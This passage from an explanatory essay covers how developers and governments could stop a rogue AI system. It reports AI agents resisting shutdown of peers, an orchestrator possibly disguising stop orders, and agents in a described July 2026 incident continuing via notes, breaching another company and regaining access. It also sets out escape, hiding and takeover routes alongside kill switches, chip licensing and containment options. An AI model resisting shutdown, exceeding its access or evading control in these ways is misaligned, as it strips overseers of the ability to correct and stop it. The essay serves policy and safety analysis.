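If each agent's failure to stop were independent, with r at 0.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in the table), 200 agents would all stop about 55% of the time. Among 10,000 agents, about 30 would carry on. But the failures would not be independent, because copies of one model that receive the same message in similar circumstances will tend to react alike. Nearly all of them would probably stop on most occasions, and on a few occasions many would carry on together. A second order might stop some of those still running, unless they have started new instances by then.

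The agents could also all be perfectly willing to stop and the work still continue. Suppose the owner never errs and switches off the agent that proposed the bad purchase, but another agent goes ahead with it anyway with probability q. The value of asking the owner falls from 6 to

6 − 4q

If another agent always goes ahead, this value is 2, the same as not asking at all. The agent that asked has behaved correctly, but the owner's veto has had no effect. An agent that expects another to take over also loses little by stopping, so it may pass every test of shutdown resistance because the group can continue without it. In July 2026, new instances continued from the notes of expired ones without any agent having to resist shutdown.

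Thornley's proposal doesn't obviously cover this. An agent with no preference about how long it runs might still prefer that its task gets done, and could leave instructions for a successor. Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement, that people remain able to correct the system as it changes, comes closer, but it would have to apply to the group and to every agent its members start.

The peer-preservation results suggest that an orchestrator can't be relied on to stop its subagents when told to. In some of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, an agent had to switch off one of its own subagents or a second copy of itself. When agents resisted in these scenarios, they intervened directly to prevent the shutdown 70% of the time, whereas in other situations they more often stalled. An orchestrator could also tell its subagents that a genuine stop order was fake, and without a signature to check,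 they would have little reason to doubt it. A stop order for a group therefore has to reach each instance without passing through another agent and prevent new instances from starting.

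## Can developers and data centres cut it off?

An AI system can ignore an order to stop, but it still needs chips, electricity and a network connection, which someone else usually controls. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped its agents by ending their runs, which did not require the agents to cooperate. This is fairly simple in principle while a system runs in data centres whose operators know it is there and want to stop it. Even then, no single switch turns it off, because a powerful AI system runs across many machines, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out. Once copies are running elsewhere, people have to find them before they can shut them down.

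### Five steps from the run to the power supply

If the delivery business's orchestrator runs in its developer's own data centre, the developer could take five steps, and the later ones generally disrupt more people. The speeds below are rough estimates for a well-prepared company that already knows which model it is looking for.

| Step | Who can do it | How fast | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
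| End the run | The developer's on-call staff | Seconds to minutes | Instances in other runs |
| Revoke credentials | The developer and every outside service that issued one | Minutes to a day or more | All the instances, and any access nobody knows about |
| Block the network | The data centre's network engineers | Minutes | Instances inside the building, which can still exchange messages |
| Isolate the weights | The few staff with access to them | Minutes for the original, days for stray copies | Instances that have already loaded the weights |
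| Power down the machines | The data centre's operator | Seconds in an emergency, hours for an orderly shutdown | Anything in other buildings |

Staff end a run by telling the software that assigns work to the chips to close every process in that run. This works only for processes the staff know about, so a developer needs a complete record of where each model is running. OpenAI apparently didn't have one in July, because it took ten days to find the last version of its research model.

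A credential is a password, key or digital token that gives a program access to a service. Without credentials, the orchestrator can't pay couriers or start new instances. But each service has to cancel its own credentials, so the developer would need help from the bank and the drone rental firm. Some tokens stay valid until they expire. Temporary ones on Amazon's cloud service can last up to 36 hours, though an administrator can remove their permissions sooner.

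Blocking the network stops AI instances from sending out orders or copies of themselves. This can happen quickly, as it did on October 4, 2021, when a faulty maintenance command accidentally disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from the internet. Service took about six hours to return, partly because the engineers' own tools relied on the same network and they had to go to the buildings in person. A developer that plans to block the network therefore needs a way to reach its machines that doesn't depend on it.

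Isolating the weights means moving the file to storage that no running system can read. This prevents new instances from starting, but it comes too late if someone has already copied the file. The time needed to copy a file of size S over a connection with capacity B is

t = S/B

A one-terabyte file would take about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, but just over nine days at 10 megabits per second. A speed limit on data leaving the building can therefore give staff days to respond. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had started using such limits to protect its model weights.

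Powering down a data centre stops every instance running there, even if the software no longer responds to commands. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, mainly for fires, which also disconnects the backup supply. Cutting only the building's outside supply takes much longer to stop the instances, because the generators start. The chips' memory empties when they lose power, but disks keep their contents, including any copy of the weights and the agents' notes, so powering down contains the system but does not neutralise it.

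The developer need not take the steps in this order. If the system may be copying itself, it makes sense to block the network first, because ending runs one by one would give the remaining instances time to send a copy out. But blocking the network also cuts off service to every customer who uses the same connection.

### What companies had in place by late 2026

OpenAI has published the most detailed procedure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false or pause the activity, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after detection. Agents would have read about 170 stored secrets in an hour at their average rate on July 19. An hour would also have been enough for one replication in Palisade's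 experiment.

The rule's best feature is that the activity stops if responders can't decide. On June 27, staff traced an alert to the right test and let the test continue. The alert was real, so the new rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed it as severe. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The rules on restarting matter just as much, because the agents regained internet access in July after the company resumed its tests.

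OpenAI eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown would save the second half-hour, but every false alarm would interrupt somebody's work. Such interruptions are acceptable in a research test but much more serious when the model schedules hospital deliveries.

OpenAI has already made a substantial sacrifice to pause research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models meant for release. Much of its work on cybersecurity and on its then-unreleased Astra model was also still on hold. This is evidence that a leading developer can stop some of its own work for weeks, but weaker evidence that one would switch off a product its customers depend on.

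Anthropic has put more emphasis on detecting sabotage than on automatic shutdown, according to Axios. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a system that can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert people. In June 2026, the White House gave the company less than 90 minutes to take down its newest AI, according to a press report quoted in OraCore's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis*. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the measure as export controls that temporarily blocked access to the company's new models.

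That order gives an idea of how quickly officials expect a developer to act, though it had nothing to do with a rogue system. A company can close a public service quickly because customers reach the model through the company's servers. Closing the service doesn't stop instances that the company runs for its own research, which is where the July incident began.

Businesses that use other companies' models can buy off switches too. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs, and MuleSoft claims the agent stays halted even if it tries to evade the order. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a similar product, Agent 365, which lets administrators quarantine unapproved agents. These products are useful for ordinary malfunctions, but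 they work only if the agent's access passes through systems the customer manages, so they would not stop an agent that had opened its own account elsewhere.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, a press release from the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, quotes a supporter who argues that no law guarantees that the biggest developers can shut their systems down. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require these developers to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. In an emergency, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The company would then have to preserve the weights and records for investigators, so shutting a model down would not mean deleting it. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

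The bill might not have covered the July incident. It applies to companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, but OpenAI never offered its research model to anyone. It also excludes events during "structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that this exclusion still applied after the agents broke into another company. A revised bill could close both gaps by covering every large model a company runs, including those it is only testing.

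In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their AI models, but the governor vetoed it. The requirement would have covered only copies under the developer's control, which is probably as much as a law can require of a developer.

A shutdown procedure that nobody has practised may not work. The campaign group ControlAI proposes in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that all advanced AI services should shut down for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't take part. This would show which businesses can't manage without AI, and whether staff know whom to call. The drill would stop only the instances on the official list, so it would not reveal a hidden deployment.

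### Chips that stop without a licence

All these measures rely on someone who knows about the system and acts against it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank known as CNAS (2024), proposed building the off switch into the chips, which would stop working unless someone kept renewing their authorisation. This is the same principle as the expiring permits for robots. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) and Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describe the main parts of such a scheme. Together they suggest the following procedure:

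1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer with its own identity.
2. If the issuer agrees to renew the licence, it signs a message containing the random number and an allowance of work, such as a number of calculations.
3. The chip checks the signature and counts down the allowance as it works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence.

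The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. The check also applies to whatever runs on the chip, so it would work against stolen or published weights, which a developer's own off switch can't reach.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes such licences as a pause button for chips that companies have already installed. Once the issuer stopped renewing the licences, each chip would stop when its own ran out. Suppose each licence allows a week of work at full speed, and the licences run out at evenly spaced times. Half the chips would stop within three and a half days and the rest by the end of the week. A system that ran its chips at a quarter of their full speed could make the same allowance last four weeks. An expiry date would prevent this, but each chip would then need a clock that its operator couldn't alter.

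The parts of a licensing system exist, though mostly in other products. Nvidia's AI chips already contain secure cryptographic modules, according to a Wired article that CNAS republished in part. In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security used a similar module in an Intel processor to show how to restrict the use of an AI model. CNAS also cites Apple's phones and laptops, whose Secure Enclave ensures that they run only legitimate operating systems.

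The quickest way to introduce licences would be to update the chips' *firmware*, the basic software built into them. CNAS suggested doing this first on chips exported to places where smuggling is likely. Petrie considers a firmware switch less secure and proposes putting thousands of separate security blocks in each new chip instead. Each block would check for a licence and stop essential operations if it found none, so an attacker could not bypass the switch by defeating one check. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

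*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that such switches would probably not withstand attack. It says that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated leading companies' hardware security, and that the relevant features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. A serious flaw could require replacing millions of expensive chips.

That warning mostly concerns governments or smugglers who physically possess the chips. An AI system that reaches a chip only over a network can't open the casing or attach wires unless it pays someone to do so. It would more likely look for a flaw in the firmware or try to steal the signing key. So the firmware version, though the quickest to deploy, may be the weakest option against a rogue AI. A hardware switch could be more useful against a rogue AI than it has been against human attackers.

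### An off switch that someone else could use

Whoever controls the licences can also stop chips that people need. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article, argues more generally that a compulsory kill switch would itself be dangerous. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company has a commercial reason to resist kill switches, since foreign customers may not buy chips that the American government could disable. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, by Nellis and Martina, reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies having.

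The usual precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s to encrypt phone calls while giving officials a way to listen in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* says that an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in 1994, and that only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The comparison is imperfect because a licence can stop a chip without revealing anyone's data. But an AI system that stole the key used to sign licences could keep its own chips running, and one that disabled the issuer could eventually stop everyone else's, including those its opponents were using for defence.

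Splitting the key among several organisations reduces the risk of forged licences, but not always the risk that an attack on the signers stops every chip. If each licence needs signatures from any three of five organisations, a thief would have to compromise three to forge one. But disabling three would stop every chip, because only two could still sign. If only two signatures were needed, an attacker would have to disable four organisations to stop the chips, but a thief could forge a licence by compromising two.

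### Finding out where the chips are

American lawmakers have so far shown more interest in locating chips than in shutting them down, mainly because they want to keep advanced chips out of China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors in a Shenzhen market openly selling H100 chips, which American export rules restrict.

One way to locate a chip is to measure how quickly it answers a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply takes a time t, the chip can be no further away than

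d = 200·t/2

with t in milliseconds and d in kilometres. A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Someone could delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer. The chip must sign its reply with a secret key, or another computer nearby could answer for it. This method can show that a chip is probably in the wrong country, but not which building it is in or what it is running.

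In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated hardware-based technology for locating chips as having low readiness, meaning that it had no working prototypes. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for an international halt to advanced AI. Their rating soon became outdated. Nvidia had built location software by December 2025, and Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, noted that researchers had demonstrated the timing method on H100 chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement location checks. An industry association to which Nvidia belongs had called such requirements "potentially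 infeasible".

The Chip Security Act, a bill that Foster co-sponsored, would require location checks on exported chips but would not require an off switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, points to a clause that says so. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found that the version a House committee passed in March gave the government up to a year to impose the checks and allowed periodic inspections as an alternative to location signals. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, sensibly argues that inspections should be random, since a company that knows the date can move its chips.

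*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the annual defence bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. A senior House Republican released the text on December 8, and the House had yet to vote on it. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. Foster's bill would be much closer to the CNAS proposal.

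Even a perfect location system would cover only some of the chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats adding location checks to firmware as a fairly well-defined technical problem, and enforcing export controls as a much messier one. Smugglers have no reason to install a firmware update that adds these checks. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had shipped about 4 million H100-generation chips, and none of them contains Petrie's security blocks.

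If every new chip needed a licence, older chips without one would gradually provide a smaller share of the world's AI compute. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that this compute would grow tenfold in two years. After that much growth, the unlicensed chips would provide only about a tenth of the total, but that would still equal all the AI compute in the world at the start of the period.

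### After the system has left

If the orchestrator has obtained a copy of its weights and rented machines under another company's name, its developer can still cancel credentials and warn others, but can no longer shut down what is running on those machines. Someone first has to find out which machines they are. Barnett and colleagues suggest starting with the system's IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Investigators could ask the network provider which customer was using it, then ask that customer's cloud company which machine was involved. If the system's traffic had passed through other computers on the way, they would have to repeat this for each one.

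Hijacked computers can mislead investigators further, because they may only pass on orders from a model running elsewhere. The difficulty depends mostly on where the model itself is running:

| Where a copy runs | What might reveal it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A rented cloud machine | Payments, account records, IP addresses | The cloud company, within minutes |
| A hijacked company server | The owner's logs, unusual traffic or power use | The owner, once aware of it |
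| Smuggled or undeclared AI chips | Electricity use, sales records, informants | Police or inspectors who can enter the building |
| Home computers | Internet traffic, or an owner who notices | Each owner separately |

Investigators have the best chance in the cloud, but its privacy protections can hinder them. Nvidia's H100 can encrypt a customer's work so that even the cloud company can't read it. The cloud company can still see how much power and network capacity the machine uses, and can always turn it off. But it may not be able to tell a rogue system from the thousands of legitimate customers who also run AI models all day.

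Identity checks could make it harder for an escaped system to rent machines. Barnett and colleagues recommend them for cloud companies, financial services and freelance job sites. The US Commerce Department's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires overseas data centres that use certain American chips to investigate who owns their customers. The rule is meant to find Chinese companies, but the records could also help investigators trace a rogue system. A company with a cooperative human owner, like the imaginary delivery business, would probably pass such a check.

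These measures can't recall a model whose weights are public, because its developer can take down the original file but can't delete the copies people have downloaded. By late 2026, the best open models were only months behind the best private ones, and OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. Barnett and colleagues point out that limiting the release of dangerous models is not technically difficult, but this works only before the weights are published. After that, the remaining options are to control the hardware or to defend the systems the model might attack.

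Controlling the hardware is hardest when the model is small. The smaller Qwen model in Palisade's experiment has 27 billion weights. If someone compresses them to four bits each, at some cost in quality, they take up

27 billion × 0.5 bytes = 13.5 gigabytes

which fits on a good gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. These cards are in homes all over the world, and proposals for licensed chips mostly leave them out. Barnett and colleagues rate the means of monitoring or restricting consumer hardware as having low readiness. They warn that tracking down a rogue system could be "very difficult or effectively impossible" in the worst case, in which many copies run on ordinary computers. It is also unclear to them whether anyone could shut such a system down. The measures they list for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid.

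## Could governments stop a system that has already spread?

Once copies of the delivery orchestrator are running on thousands of home computers and hijacked servers, and nobody has a list of them, governments can't switch them off one machine at a time. They would have to attack something that all the copies depend on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three ways of doing this: exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics on the ground, shutting down the global internet, and sending specialised AI after the rogue one.

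Michael Vermeer is a physical scientist at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. He picked these options because each might reach the whole world and the United States might be able to carry them out quickly and alone. He considers them only for an AI system that is about to cause a catastrophe. He left out conventional strikes on power or computing facilities, which would be hard to carry out worldwide. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly argues that, without nuclear weapons, neither of two rival powers could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland.

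### Matching the measure to the emergency

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's report before RAND published it, sorts containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Measures | Example for the delivery business |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, up to a single data centre | The developer shuts down the building where the orchestrator runs |
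| 1 | Shutting down cloud regions, disconnecting parts of the network, disabling robots | Several countries cut off the cloud regions it rents and ground its drones |
| 2 | Shutting down power and factories over a wide area | A government blacks out every region where copies may be running |

An internet shutdown belongs in Class 1, and a nuclear pulse would have the effects of Class 2. The boundaries between classes are rough, and Gruetzemacher lists AI countermeasures under Class 0 in one place and Class 1 in another.

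Ideally, authorities would use a class of measures once the harm the system would otherwise go on to do exceeded the harm from the measures themselves. That future harm is much harder to estimate than the harm so far, but a government that waits for actual losses to match the harm a shutdown would do will have given the copies time to multiply.

Authorities may also be unable to escalate gradually. Gruetzemacher expects that a system that has escaped one data centre will rarely be in only two or three, so the response could jump from closing one building to disconnecting whole regions. Class 2 measures would do so much harm that he reserves them for cases where people are about to lose control of their future.

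### A nuclear burst at high altitude

When a nuclear warhead explodes high above the ground, its gamma rays knock electrons loose from molecules in the air. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and they give off an intense radio pulse. Any wire below acts as an antenna. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, so a conductor one centimetre long picks up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

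which can destroy small components. Longer wires pick up more. A slower part of the same pulse drives currents through long power lines and can damage the grid.

Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* describes the best-known high-altitude nuclear test, Starfish Prime. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and about 300 street lights failed in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. An attack today may do more damage, because the attacker would explode the warhead lower and closer, and modern chips are more delicate than the electronics of 1962.

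Buildings would protect much of what the AI system needs. A windowless metal-sided building weakens the pulse's field tenfold, which reduces the 500 volts to 50. Many data centres offer this kind of protection. The American military standard for hardened rooms requires a ten-thousandfold reduction, which would leave 0.05 volts. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer concludes that, without setting off a real pulse, nobody can know how much equipment would fail.

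The number of warheads is another obstacle. A bigger bomb doesn't produce a much stronger field, and a burst high enough to cover a continent produces a weak one. Each burst gives more than 75% of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. If the bursts have to cover a fraction f of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land, the number needed is

n = f × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 1,500f

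Covering a tenth of the land would take 150 bursts, and covering all of it would take 1,500, nearly as many warheads as the United States has deployed. The bursts would also have to be spaced out because the air needs time to recover between them, and nobody knows how long that takes.

A nuclear electromagnetic pulse would do enormous harm to people. A pulse strong enough to cripple the system would probably also cripple the power grid and telephone networks, which people would need to fight whatever survived. If the system had shielded robots or stored backups, it might recover before people did. The detonation would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might fire back.

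Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold, and his reasoning implies that the weapon would have almost no use. If authorities know which data centres to hit, they can cut the power instead; otherwise, they would have to black out whole continents. The exception is a data centre in a country that refuses to help, but an attack there is also the most likely to provoke a nuclear response.

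### Shutting down the internet

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks that constantly exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach. If the companies that run the largest backbone networks all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Vermeer doubts that the US government could arrange this alone, because most of these companies are probably based abroad and their automatic systems might reverse such a sudden change.

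The domain name system, which translates names such as a shop's web address into numerical addresses, is easier for one government to reach. Twelve operators run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine of the operators are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the root servers stopped, other computers would keep using stored copies of the directory, but most lookups would fail after about a day. However, names exist for people's convenience, and a program can keep a list of the numerical addresses instead.

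The third method is to disconnect cables. More than 600 submarine cables are in use or planned, and networks meet at over 1,000 exchange points. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though private links and satellites would still carry some. Vermeer thinks a complete physical shutdown could not be completed quickly enough to be useful, because thousands of people would have to disconnect equipment at hundreds of sites.

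A partial shutdown would slow the spread of large models considerably but would hardly affect coordination between copies already in place. Copying a one-terabyte set of weights over a surviving link of one megabit per second would take about three months by the earlier formula, t = S/B, and copying a compressed 13.5-gigabyte model would take 30 hours. Sending a page of instructions would take less than a tenth of a second.

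Governments have often shut down internet access in their own countries. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. In January 2011 Egypt's internet providers withdrew about 3,500 routes on government orders, most of them within an hour. The shutdown lasted five days and cost at least $90 million, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. One provider stayed connected for most of that time, and some Egyptians reached foreign providers by telephone line. In November 2019 Iran took about a day to cut its connectivity to roughly 5% of normal, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks. Banks and some local services kept working because Iran had already built a domestic network.

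These cases suggest that a national shutdown is feasible but would probably have gaps, even if the government had authority over every provider. A worldwide shutdown would require scores of governments to act together, which none has rehearsed.

The best comparison for the harm to people is an accident on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and it took six days to get 97% of the affected computers working again. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurance analyst Parametrix estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. Researchers in San Diego later found signs of disruption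 at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could check.

Multiplying those losses by a hundred would give too high an estimate, because the affected machines were concentrated in large organisations that depend on them heavily. But people knew the cause within hours, a remedy existed, nobody was trying to prevent the repairs, and the internet stayed up, so staff could look up what to do.

Vermeer judges that attacks on the internet's routing or domain name systems might be feasible for a while, but would at best contain the AI system. People would then have to find and remove it without using the internet themselves.

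### Sending AI after AI

The most targeted option, and the most speculative, is to release other programs that spread from computer to computer and act against the rogue copies. Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist suggested *digital vermin*, which would use up processing power and leave less for the copies. A *hunter/killer AI* would find the copies and delete them. In the earlier model of growth and removal, vermin would lower the copies' growth rate and hunters would raise their removal rate.

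A hunter would have a large advantage in computing power, because governments could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system might have only the machines it could hijack. Vermeer thinks this might compensate for restrictions that keep the hunter under human control. Without those restrictions, the hunter could also become a system that people can't stop.

*Option control* explores a more general form of this worry. If only superintelligent agents can stop a superintelligent agent, those agents could together take over, and it may be hard to prevent them from cooperating. The experiments in which models protected other agents from shutdown are a reason to test whether a hunter will delete other AI agents, particularly if it runs on the same model as its target.

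Fighting one self-spreading program with another has an early precedent. In August 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that entered Windows computers, deleted a worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix. Its search for more machines generated so much traffic that it disrupted the US Navy's internal network and Air Canada's check-in desks. Welchia's author apparently meant well, and the worm was far simpler than any program that could find and remove an AI system.

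The police did better against the Emotet botnet. The US Justice Department counted 1.6 million infected machines between April 2020 and January 2021. German investigators began investigating Emotet in August 2018, and in January 2021 police from eight countries took over its servers. They used the botnet's own update channel to distribute a file that removed it from infected machines on April 25. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a working program that can hunt down and remove a system that has spread, and it depended on the infected machines taking commands from a few servers. Copies of an AI model that can each plan for themselves do not need such servers.

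Even so, Emotet returned in November 2021, when criminals used another botnet to reinstall it. By the following March, researchers at the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries.

Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options. He suggests using them first, then restricting the internet, with the nuclear pulse as an absolute last resort. This order makes practical sense because the tools need a working network to reach the rogue system. However, the rogue system could use the same network to keep spreading while the tools searched for it.

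### Why containment only resets the clock

Authorities might disconnect several countries, see the delivery system go quiet, and reconnect those countries before neutralising the dormant copies. Gruetzemacher compares this to resetting the clock, because the danger may return at nearly its former size. The system's second attempt could be even harder to stop, because it would have learned from the first.

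Some copies would survive by accident, on backup disks or on machines that were switched off at the time. An adversarial system could also prepare for containment by hiding parts of its weights on household devices, along with a small program that waits for signs that services are returning. Gruetzemacher admits that such a system might run very slowly.

Searching for dormant copies is difficult because the system can spread again from the few that inspectors miss. If 10,000 copies are hidden and inspectors have a 99.9% chance of finding each one, ten will remain on average. For a 95% chance of finding them all, the chance of missing any given copy could be no more than about five in a million. The remaining copies would restart from a much weaker position if people had closed the accounts and repaired the flaws that the system had relied on. After OpenAI's partial repair in July 2026, however,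 its agents were exchanging messages again within three days.

Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in November 2008, suggests how long it can take to neutralise a system that has already spread. Estimates of its peak size run from several million to 15 million computers. Infected machines looked for instructions at web addresses that changed every day, so a group of companies and researchers registered or blocked the addresses in advance. When the worm's creators raised the number of addresses from 250 a day to 50,000, the group persuaded registries in more than 100 countries to help. As a result, the creators had largely lost control of the infected machines by the middle of 2009.

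Nearly a million computers were still infected with the Conficker worm six years after the Conficker Working Group had cut off its creators' control, according to Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. If infections peaked at 9 million, the number had halved only about every two years, even though Microsoft had offered a fix before the worm appeared. National clean-up centres had made no visible difference. Removal was this slow even though the worm's creators had abandoned it and no one was resisting its removal.

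Gruetzemacher suggests computers should restart in a restricted "safe mode" after an incident, so that people can check them before reconnecting them. The only certain way to stop the system is to leave the containment measures in place indefinitely or replace the networks and computers. He doubts any government would do either unless the damage had been close to existential, because people would be strongly tempted to switch idle equipment back on if it seemed clean.

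### Could people stop a far more capable system at all?

The precedents involve criminals and simple programs. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people would have no chance against a *superintelligence*, an AI that surpasses humans at every mental task.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would understand that people switch off systems that frighten them, so it would behave well until they no longer could. It might then use methods its opponents did not understand. They compare people to Aztec soldiers watching a Spanish ship arrive, who had no way of foreseeing guns. They still expect the superintelligence to win, just as anyone can predict that a top chess program will win without being able to predict its moves. They conclude that nobody should build such a system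 with anything like today's methods, because humanity would not survive to learn from a defeat.

If they are right, none of Vermeer's three options would work, because his report is public and the system would already have prepared for them.

The chess comparison is the weakest part of this argument, because chess players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster with an extra queen would usually beat the best program in a slow game. An AI system that has just escaped is at a material disadvantage, with no chip factories, few capable robots and perhaps no income. Cleverness can make up for some of these shortages, but it isn't obvious that it can make up for all of them before people react. The argument is much stronger for a system that waits, because it gains resources as companies connect AI to more money and machinery, without having to do anything suspicious.

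Two groups of researchers at RAND have challenged the idea that superintelligence could do anything it liked. Edward Geist and Alvin Moon looked for limits that bind any computer, however intelligent. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, propose building defences on such limits, which they group into limits on computation, on information and on moving things in the physical world.

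A 256-bit encryption key illustrates the first kind. It has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all. *Governable AI* (2025) argues that such protection holds however intelligent the attacker is, as long as the underlying mathematical problem really is hard and nobody leaks the key.

The first condition is less certain than it sounds, because most modern encryption rests on problems that experts believe are hard but have not proved to be. AI systems are now good enough at mathematics that a shortcut is a serious worry. *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that theorems about hardness concern general solutions to a whole class of problems, so a particular case may still be easy to solve.

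Limits on information are firmer. Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. As AIvan becomes more capable, the pair take their keys offline, block stray radio signals and adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally they use a *one-time pad*, a random key as long as the message, which they never use again. Combining the message m with the key k gives the ciphertext

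c = m ⊕ k

where ⊕ flips each bit of the message whose matching key bit is 1. For any message of that length, some key would have produced the same c, and all keys are equally likely. AIvan therefore learns nothing about the content, even with unlimited computing power.

A government might encrypt shutdown orders to power stations with one-time keys, so that an AI system couldn't read them in advance. Proving that an order is genuine takes another one-time key. People would have to deliver the keys by hand and guard them, and the system could still try to block the orders.

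AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems, uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow until large movements become unpredictable for any intelligence. A takeover plan that relied on precise forecasts would therefore be fragile. But a capable system could revise its plan as events unfolded, and its opponents would be no better at forecasting.

The AI system may find it easiest to persuade someone to hand over the key. Yudkowsky tested something like this by playing an AI in a box while another person acted as its guard, and he often talked the guard into letting him out. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is never certain and risks discovery, so defenders should require several people to agree. Suppose the system has a 20% chance of persuading any one person. If three people decide independently, it persuades all of them only 0.8% of the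 time. But if it tried 100 sites with separate guards, it would have a 55% chance of succeeding at one or more. Whether this protection is good enough depends on whether guards who refuse also raise the alarm, because at least one guard would almost certainly refuse during the first attempt.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND work, argues that people have already beaten many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges in an Iranian nuclear plant that had no connection to the internet. The commentary also argues that people probably couldn't protect all the world's weapons, water supplies and power stations in this way, especially if AI improves quickly. It still recommends trying, because defences around infrastructure would work against anyone's AI, including models with public weights.

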